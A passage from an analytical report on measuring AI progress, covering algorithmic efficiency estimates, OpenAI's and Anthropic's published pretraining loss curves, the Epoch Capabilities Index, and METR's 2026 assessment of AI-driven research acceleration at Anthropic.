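The formula treats compute and methods as separate factors, but some methods help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. It mainly compared the LSTM, a network design that processes text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

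Extending those curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a gain of 352x for the switch to the Transformer. A better balance between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes 3.7x, and everything else contributes 2.6x. The combined gain is about 3,360x, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated for roughly the same period. A developer working at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20x from a decade of better methods, less than the 32x from faster hardware.

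So part of what looks like steady invention may be developers using the same few ideas at ever larger scale. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the headline numbers depend on extrapolating the curves by four orders of magnitude or more. The headline numbers also exclude post-training, and their estimate of the gains from better data comes from other work. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, because models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

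Whitfill and colleagues go further and model spending on compute as a cause of better methods, so that progress slows in proportion if compute growth slows. Effective compute still largely works as a description of past jumps, since GPT-4 did gain from the Transformer at the scale where OpenAI trained it. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that efficiency will keep improving at the same rate regardless of what happens to compute.

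### Post-training counted as compute

Researchers can also express a post-training gain as the extra training compute that would have raised a model's score by the same amount. Davidson and colleagues did this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Epoch AI, they usually found that a single technique was equivalent to 5x to 30x more training compute. Ho and a colleague later estimated the gain from early reasoning models at about 10x on two tests, one of science questions and one of mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement on the scale of the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

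Multiplying these figures can overstate the total gain. Three techniques worth 10x each would give less than 1,000x together if two of them fix the same mistakes. The gains also depend on the model. Ho thinks reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* already includes some post-training gains in its estimate of 6x a year, so multiplying that by another 10x for reasoning would count part of the gain twice.

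Ho considers the few publicly available figures on reinforcement learning insufficient to fit a trend. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training.

Growth like that gets expensive once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, because another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes total compute more than five times larger. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the length of tasks that models complete, predicted for this reason that the fast progress of the reasoning era would slow in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

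An efficiency gain measured on pretraining loss can miss progress from post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes nearly all the progress of that period to post-training, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. Over those years, OpenAI's models became able to complete far longer tasks. Ivanov found that open-weight models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, can also keep rising while pretraining loss stays fixed.

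Measuring on benchmarks, by contrast, can overstate the efficiency gain, because developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it equally better at real work. Ho discounts the fast estimates only slightly for this, because models carry some of their gains over to new tasks.

### Anthropic's methods in 2026

The best evidence on how fast methods are currently improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives no efficiency rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the published findings. Anthropic's models were improving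 at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The estimated speedup fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models, and ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

If growth in compute did not speed up, methods must have improved more than twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026) makes this inference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and puts the speedup at 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Suppose compute and methods each used to add half an order of magnitude a year, for a total of one. If the total doubles to two while compute still adds a half, methods must add one and a half, three times what they added before.

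If training compute grows 5x a year and better methods used to add another 3x, effective compute used to grow 15x a year. Doubling the pace of capability growth would then require effective compute to grow 15 × 15, or 225x, a year, and methods would have to supply 45x of that. For the 1.4x speedup, methods would have to supply about 9x. Both figures assume that each point on the capability index requires the same multiple of effective compute, which nobody has shown, so they are rough guides at best.

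METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is less than half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more of it. In the model Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute speeds up progress by about 37% even if labour stays the same.

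## Pretraining loss as published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders have had to estimate the compute and the efficiency gains behind recent models. Pretraining loss reflects both, since it falls with more compute, better data or better methods. Companies had almost never published it for their frontier models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic followed on 4 December. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the four years before, and people disagree about why.

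### How log-perplexity works

Log-perplexity and cross-entropy are other names for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. Here is the calculation with made-up probabilities:

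| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average, 2.30, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^2.30, or about 10, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A probability of one half for the correct token adds 0.69 to the total, one in a hundred adds 4.6, and zero adds infinity. Ivanov uses this to show that loss doesn't always track ability, since a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

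Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. A computer can store text in fewer bits if it can guess what comes next. A token takes one bit to store if the model gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if the model gave it one quarter. A thousand tokens of OpenAI's test code would take about 1,430 bits at GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99, and about 1,310 bits at GPT-4's loss of about 0.91.

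The test text has to be new to the model, since otherwise a low loss may only mean that the model memorised it. OpenAI uses code from its own private codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff about that model, quotes one of them calling the codebase their best held-out test, because they know it has never been public. They joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

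### OpenAI's figures

The table gives some of the published values. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 40% |
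| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (2026) | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The last two rows come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which lists the main statements in OpenAI's post. The 0.76 model is probably GPT-6.2 Astra or a closely related model. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

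Mowshowitz notes that loss was almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, started falling again with GPT-5.3, and was about the same for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-4.5. He notes that the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge. OpenAI also has an internal model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2. The 2026 drop reached OpenAI's customers over several releases, but it totaled about 0.14 from GPT-5.2 to the model with a loss of 0.76, more than the whole fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

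Loss tracks the abilities of existing models much better than it predicts those of future ones. Pachocki could match a loss of 0.76 to mathematics because the model already existed. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz relays, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan, who runs science at Anthropic, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But forecasting general strength is easier than forecasting that a specific ability will arrive at 0.70, and OpenAI has no earlier model to support its expectation for that range.

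### The change of pace in early 2026

METR analysed OpenAI's data two days after its release. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted each model's loss against its release date, leaving out the internal model, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The best fit put the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR later updated the analysis, and according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the speedup ranges from about four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend.

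This makes it hard to say how large the jumps were in months of trend. From GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by about 0.15:

at the old rate: 0.15 ÷ 0.022 × 12 ≈ 82 months

at the new rate: 0.15 ÷ 0.156 × 12 ≈ 12 months

The same jump therefore represents nearly seven years of progress at the old rate, or about one at the new rate. The two models were about three and a half years apart. Under the usual convention of keeping the old rate until a new one is well established, OpenAI was more than three years ahead of trend by autumn 2026.

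The old rate of 0.022 a year is an odd baseline, though, because OpenAI's loss fell unevenly. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most a year apart, and then by only about 0.01 in the more than two years from GPT-4 to o3. The size of the 2026 speedup therefore depends on the starting model. Starting from GPT-4, the old rate is only a few thousandths a year, which makes the speedup dozens of times rather than seven. Starting from GPT-4.5, the best pretrained model before 2026, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year to reach the 0.76 model, roughly three times the 0.022 rate.

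Loss therefore fell much faster in 2026 than from 2023 to 2025, but perhaps not much faster than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when it fell by at least 0.08 a year. That earlier rate is based on only two models, and release dates can lag training by months, so the comparison shows only that loss has fallen at roughly this rate before.

Going from 0.76 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about three years at the old rate and about five or six months at the new one. The choice of rate would therefore greatly change how someone prepares for the abilities that Pachocki expects in that range.

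### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chart runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. The lowest point is the most capable system the company has deployed internally, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The chart can't show whether Claude models are better or worse at prediction than OpenAI's, because each company measured loss on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict than other code. Boilerplate, for example, gives a much lower loss than unusual research code.

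The companies also use different tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens), which affects the loss per token. Suppose a model gives the word "unbelievable" a total probability of 1 in 64. If its tokenizer treats the word as one token, the loss is 4.16. If the tokenizer splits the word into three tokens, the average loss per token is 1.39, even though the model predicts the word equally well.

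oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that only the slopes can be compared. Even slopes need some care, because the units affect how steep they look. In the tokenizer example, the finer split would make every improvement look a third as large. It is safest to compare whether and when the curves bend.

METR added a discussion of Anthropic's loss to the November analysis and found that it also appeared to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's loss was fairly flat until 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling, which may partly explain why OpenAI's speedup stands out more.

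### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

One possible cause is that AI has started to speed up AI research. The timing fits, because by early 2026 developers were using AI agents for much of their programming. In its October assessment, METR had tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, although Tadepalli put the share below half. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If AI assistance caused the bend, the fast rate should continue or increase, because better models would help build the next ones.

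gw thinks there is a duller explanation. OpenAI had spent about two years failing to scale up its pretraining. In about March 2026, right around the bend, it had a new model with the codename Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used a stock of chips that it had not been able to put to good use before. There were five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates for the largest training runs are three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a bigger run after Spud, or for several that overlapped.

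gw does not claim to know that this is true. The argument is that it should be the default explanation, which other explanations have to beat, and that METR was wrong to leave it out.

This explanation is a good default because it accounts for both the flat years and the bend, while AI assistance accounts only for the bend. It also fits Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's return to smaller models after GPT-4.5. But Anthropic's loss had no flat stretch, and its decline also seems to have sped up in 2026. That suggests something affected both companies, though the evidence for Anthropic's speedup is weaker.

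The two causes can also work together. AI agents may have helped OpenAI's researchers solve the pretraining problems, and a large stock of chips makes faster research more useful. The loss of OpenAI's next few models would be the best test, because a one-off recovery should fade once OpenAI has used up the stored research, while a speedup from AI assistance should not.

If gw is right, OpenAI has unintentionally done something like what Larsen, Lifland and Westover warned about, which is to pause scaling and then catch up rapidly. The flat period gave OpenAI's staff nearly three years with models of similar pretraining strength, but it did not make the eventual step any smaller.

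Raschka wants to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Outsiders can see that loss fell, but not how much compute OpenAI used to lower it.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how OpenAI measured loss. The test set is all code, and developers now emphasise code more in training. A model that has seen far more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share sharply in 2026, some of the drop in loss would come from specialisation in code.

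Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A change of tokenizer may also have distorted the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used a newer one, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. This could have hidden some of the real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the earlier years look flatter than they were and exaggerating the contrast with 2026. The switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a bend in 2026.

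OpenAI has long used the same kind of test. If its researchers choose between training methods partly by their loss on company code, they will gradually favour methods that suit that code, even if no model ever trains on it. Kaplan also warns that a developer can change the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation, which would matter more if companies used loss as a limit on development.

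For a study of open-weight models, Ivanov collected three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. Loss on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the choice of mix hardly changed the results. Models that predicted code better generally predicted other text better too, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's chart reflects only an improvement in code.

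Ivanov's study doesn't settle the matter. It found that the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong, and OpenAI's test uses a single dataset from one company's codebase. None of the models in the study came from OpenAI. Loss on a second held-out set of ordinary prose, which OpenAI could presumably measure in a few days, would answer Ord's objection much better.

### What loss leaves out

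Loss covers only pretraining, and Kaplan uses OpenAI's figures to show how much it leaves out. The table lists those figures alongside AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
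| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in OpenAI's group but scored 12 points below o3, because o3 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. A pretrained model with a low loss will usually be at least fairly capable, but reinforcement learning can make it much more capable. Kaplan therefore describes loss as a lower bound on capability.

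At the trend rate of 0.022 a year, the loss difference between GPT-4o and o3 equals about one month of progress, while the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 equals about 15. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best ECI score, a measure of capability, rises by 16.6 points a year. If AECI points are worth about the same, the step from GPT-4o to o3 was 16 months of progress and the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was seven. A safety team that relied on loss to decide how closely to examine a new model would have put most of its effort into GPT-4.5 and treated o3 as nearly the same model as GPT-4o.

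The three Sonnets show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses were so close that Anthropic may have built them on the same or very similar pretrained models, though this is only an inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after 3.5 and still scored 10 points higher, which is about seven months of progress at the trend rate.

Part of the reason is that a loss test gives the model no chance to reason. The tester supplies the text and checks the probability the model assigns to each next token. A reasoning model such as o3 can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a hard question. This can greatly improve benchmark scores, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not lower a model's perplexity.

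### Why the capability indices did not bend

METR found no acceleration in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI) to match the apparent sevenfold or so speedup in pretraining in 2026. In a METR research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in pretraining loss. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher either because it predicts text better or because it makes better use of a long answer. The balance between these two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

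In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, but its models learned to reason at length and their scores rose quickly. In 2026 the loss fell steeply. The indices could have kept rising at about the same pace if the gains from longer reasoning slowed as the gains from pretraining picked up.

This is plausible, and the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 supports the idea of two separate sources of progress. But it requires the two to roughly offset each other at the right moment, and nobody has yet measured whether they did. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. The indices may also be too noisy to show a change of pace within a few months. Or post-training may not yet have made full use of the stronger pretrained models, in which case some of the capability gain from the 2026 drop in loss is still to come.

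Timing differences between companies also fit the idea of separate sources. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, a bend in a company's scores reflects when it adopted a method, and its loss curve can bend at a different time for a different reason.

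### How much capability rises when loss stays fixed

Ivanov's study of open-weight models puts a number on the progress that loss misses. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Anyone can download these models, so Ivanov could measure the loss of each pretrained version directly and adjust it for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a simple formula:

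ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

In this formula, a, b and c are fitted constants. The important one is c, the yearly rise in ECI for open-weight models with the same loss. It was estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, which is a close fit for something so simple.

The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. Ivanov associates 6.9 of those points, or about 52%, with release date, which stands in for everything that improved over the period except pretraining. That includes better reinforcement learning and probably some tuning to the benchmarks, so 6.9 points may slightly overstate the real gain in ability. Restricting the data to one company's models changed the estimate more than other checks did, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

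Ivanov's figure may be too low for the leading closed models. Between GPT-4o and o3, AECI rose by 22 points in less than a year with almost no change in pretraining loss, more than three times Ivanov's rate. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7, it rose by 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year, about twice Ivanov's rate. These examples use a different version of the index and cover the first wave of reasoning training, when gains were unusually large, whereas every model in Ivanov's study was already a reasoning model. They still suggest that a leading developer with a new post-training method can make large capability jumps without lowering its pretraining loss.

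## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Benchmarks test the finished model, so they measure post-training gains that pretraining loss misses. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming exercises, with an agreed way of scoring them. Each one can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. A test that was hard for GPT-3 is too easy to distinguish between the models of 2026, and GPT-3 would have scored near zero on a test that can.

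### Raw scores from GPT-3 to GPT-5

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's last two generational steps, GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5, by subtracting the older flagship's score from the newer one's on each benchmark. It used different tests for each step because most of the tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were nearly solved before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, an academic exam, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. For each step, Epoch AI picked tests that AI researchers cited widely at the time and that the older model struggled with. For GPT-5 these included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a collection from school competitions) and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest.

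Epoch AI found large gains on both steps. This is good evidence that both steps were big, but it doesn't reliably show which was bigger, because Epoch chose tests that the older model did badly on, and such tests always leave room for a large gain.

Epoch AI also lacked scores for the original GPT-4 on the three harder tests. It used the June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and the much-updated GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 for the mock AIME. It calls the results a loose lower bound on the gain from the original model. That seems right for the mock AIME, but the gains on the other two tests may be slightly too large, because the June version scored about four points lower than the March original on Epoch AI's combined index.

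Percentage points have a further problem. Epoch AI notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%, although both count as five points. The first halves the number of mistakes and the second removes only a tenth of them. One can put a number on the difference by using the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the marks won divided by the marks lost:

from 50% to 55%: ln(55/45) − ln(50/50) ≈ 0.20

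from 90% to 95%: ln(95/5) − ln(90/10) ≈ 0.75

On this scale, the step near the top is almost four times as large. Once a model scores 99%, its successor can gain at most one percentage point, no matter how much better it is.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To put benchmarks of different difficulty on the single ECI scale, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

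expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%. The number a sets how steeply scores rise around that point. In Lewis's example, a is 1. A model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart.

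Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit a large table of results. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 have few useful benchmarks in common, the models released between them link the two. Scores close to 0% or 100% have little influence, because a wide range of capabilities would produce them. Benchmarks with steep curves separate models more precisely than those with shallow curves, but they saturate sooner.

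A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The results come from Epoch AI's own testing, independent leaderboards, and developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI relies on the first two sources to limit that bias, but it can't do much about developers who train their models to do well on particular tests.

Epoch AI set the ECI's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero is arbitrary too, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% better than one that scores 130. Differences between scores are meaningful, because on any given benchmark each extra point multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, whether it starts at 100 or at 140.

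Equal gains on the index needn't be equally useful in practice. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be 4.8 doublings, or about a 27-fold increase, close to the 25-fold increase METR measured.

### The trend, and whether it has accelerated

The best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and has risen by about 14 a year for reasoning models. Epoch AI got these rates by fitting one line to the scores of 10 record-setting models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the scores of 13, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

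The second line also starts higher, at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when the first line had reached about 132.6. This 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate and is in addition to the faster growth that followed.

Other analyses of the index give somewhat different rates, such as the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov used. A seven-point jump equals six months of progress at 14 points a year and five months at 16.6, so the choice of rate matters less here than it did for pretraining loss.

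In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the acceleration more formally. It tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, on each of four capability measures. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. For three of the measures (ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several curves that bend steadily upward did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't settle its shape.

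Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a line between successive records, as if progress were continuous, and its main result held.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work, though the data include only about a year of earlier models for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reward a model automatically. The rate of 14 points a year may therefore overstate progress on work that is harder to grade.

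### Jumps between releases, in months of trend

The jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 are about the same size on ECI. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data includes a score of 104.6 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 scored 21 points more than InstructGPT, and GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. However, InstructGPT's interval runs from 80 to 112, so the first jump could have been much larger or somewhat smaller.

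The conversion of GPT-4 to GPT-5 into months depends on the rate:

at 6 points a year: 23.8 ÷ 6 × 12 ≈ 48 months

at 14 points a year: 23.8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 20 months

The actual gap was 29 months, so GPT-5 arrived about a year and a half earlier than it would have at the pace of 2023.

The table divides the record into smaller steps, using scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. It uses a rate of 6 points a year for steps from non-reasoning models and 14 for the rest.

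| Step | Gain in ECI | Months of trend | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 23 | 24 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 28 | 7 |
| o1 to o3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
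| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

The step from GPT-4o to o1 is by far the largest relative to trend. OpenAI made 28 months of progress in seven months, with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-5 scored 150.0, compared with 150.1 on the reasoning trend line at its release date.

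From o1 onwards, each OpenAI step in the table equals at most four months of progress at the trend rate, and its size roughly matches the time between releases. The four steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol add up to 11 points in 11 months, nearly half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anthropic's steps are more uneven, and its largest recent one came 12 days after the release of Opus 4.8.

The smaller gains are close to the limit of what the index can detect. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5 and 158.7 to 164.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that took many of the same tests share some of the error, so the difference between their scores is probably more certain than the intervals suggest. Even so, a two-point step is weak evidence of a real difference in capability.

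### Changes of leader

GPT-4 held the top score on the index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. These figures come from a count by Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

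Since o1, no new leader has beaten the previous one by more than 3.2 points. Margins were larger in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points in September and o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0 three months later. Among reasoning models, the median new leader beat the old one by about 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress at the trend rate. A leader also keeps first place for roughly eight weeks, as one would expect if developers release a model about as soon as it can take the lead.

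The contest has been less open than "changed hands" suggests. Epoch AI's data contain 17 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI made 12 of them. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. For a company that wants to study each model before building the next, breaking its own records in quick succession is more of a concern than losing first place to a rival.

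By September 2026 the leading models were very close together:

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
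| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 13 August | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 12 August | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 5 August | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

The top four scores are within 1.4 points of each other, which is about five weeks of growth at the trend rate. By mid-August, Claude Fable 5 had led for longer than the median leading model, and the frontier was two points below the trend line, which had reached 164.5. That gap is within the normal scatter. These data end before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. A flagship released in early December would need a score of about 169 to be on trend, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

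### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Scores for released models are only part of the record, because developers use stronger models internally. METR had access to scores for some of those internal models when it assessed Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for the data analysis.

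The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the index. METR estimated that AECI scores rose about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and have risen about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an estimate in the system card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smallest class, was about 1.7 and rose to 1.9 when the newer internal models were added.

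According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 it got when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, making the comparison between developers unfair to it. The 1.9 figure would be too high only under the first explanation, and the published evidence isn't enough to choose between them.

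METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's staff had seen figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, and forecasts for a future model. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause of the speedup are also redacted.

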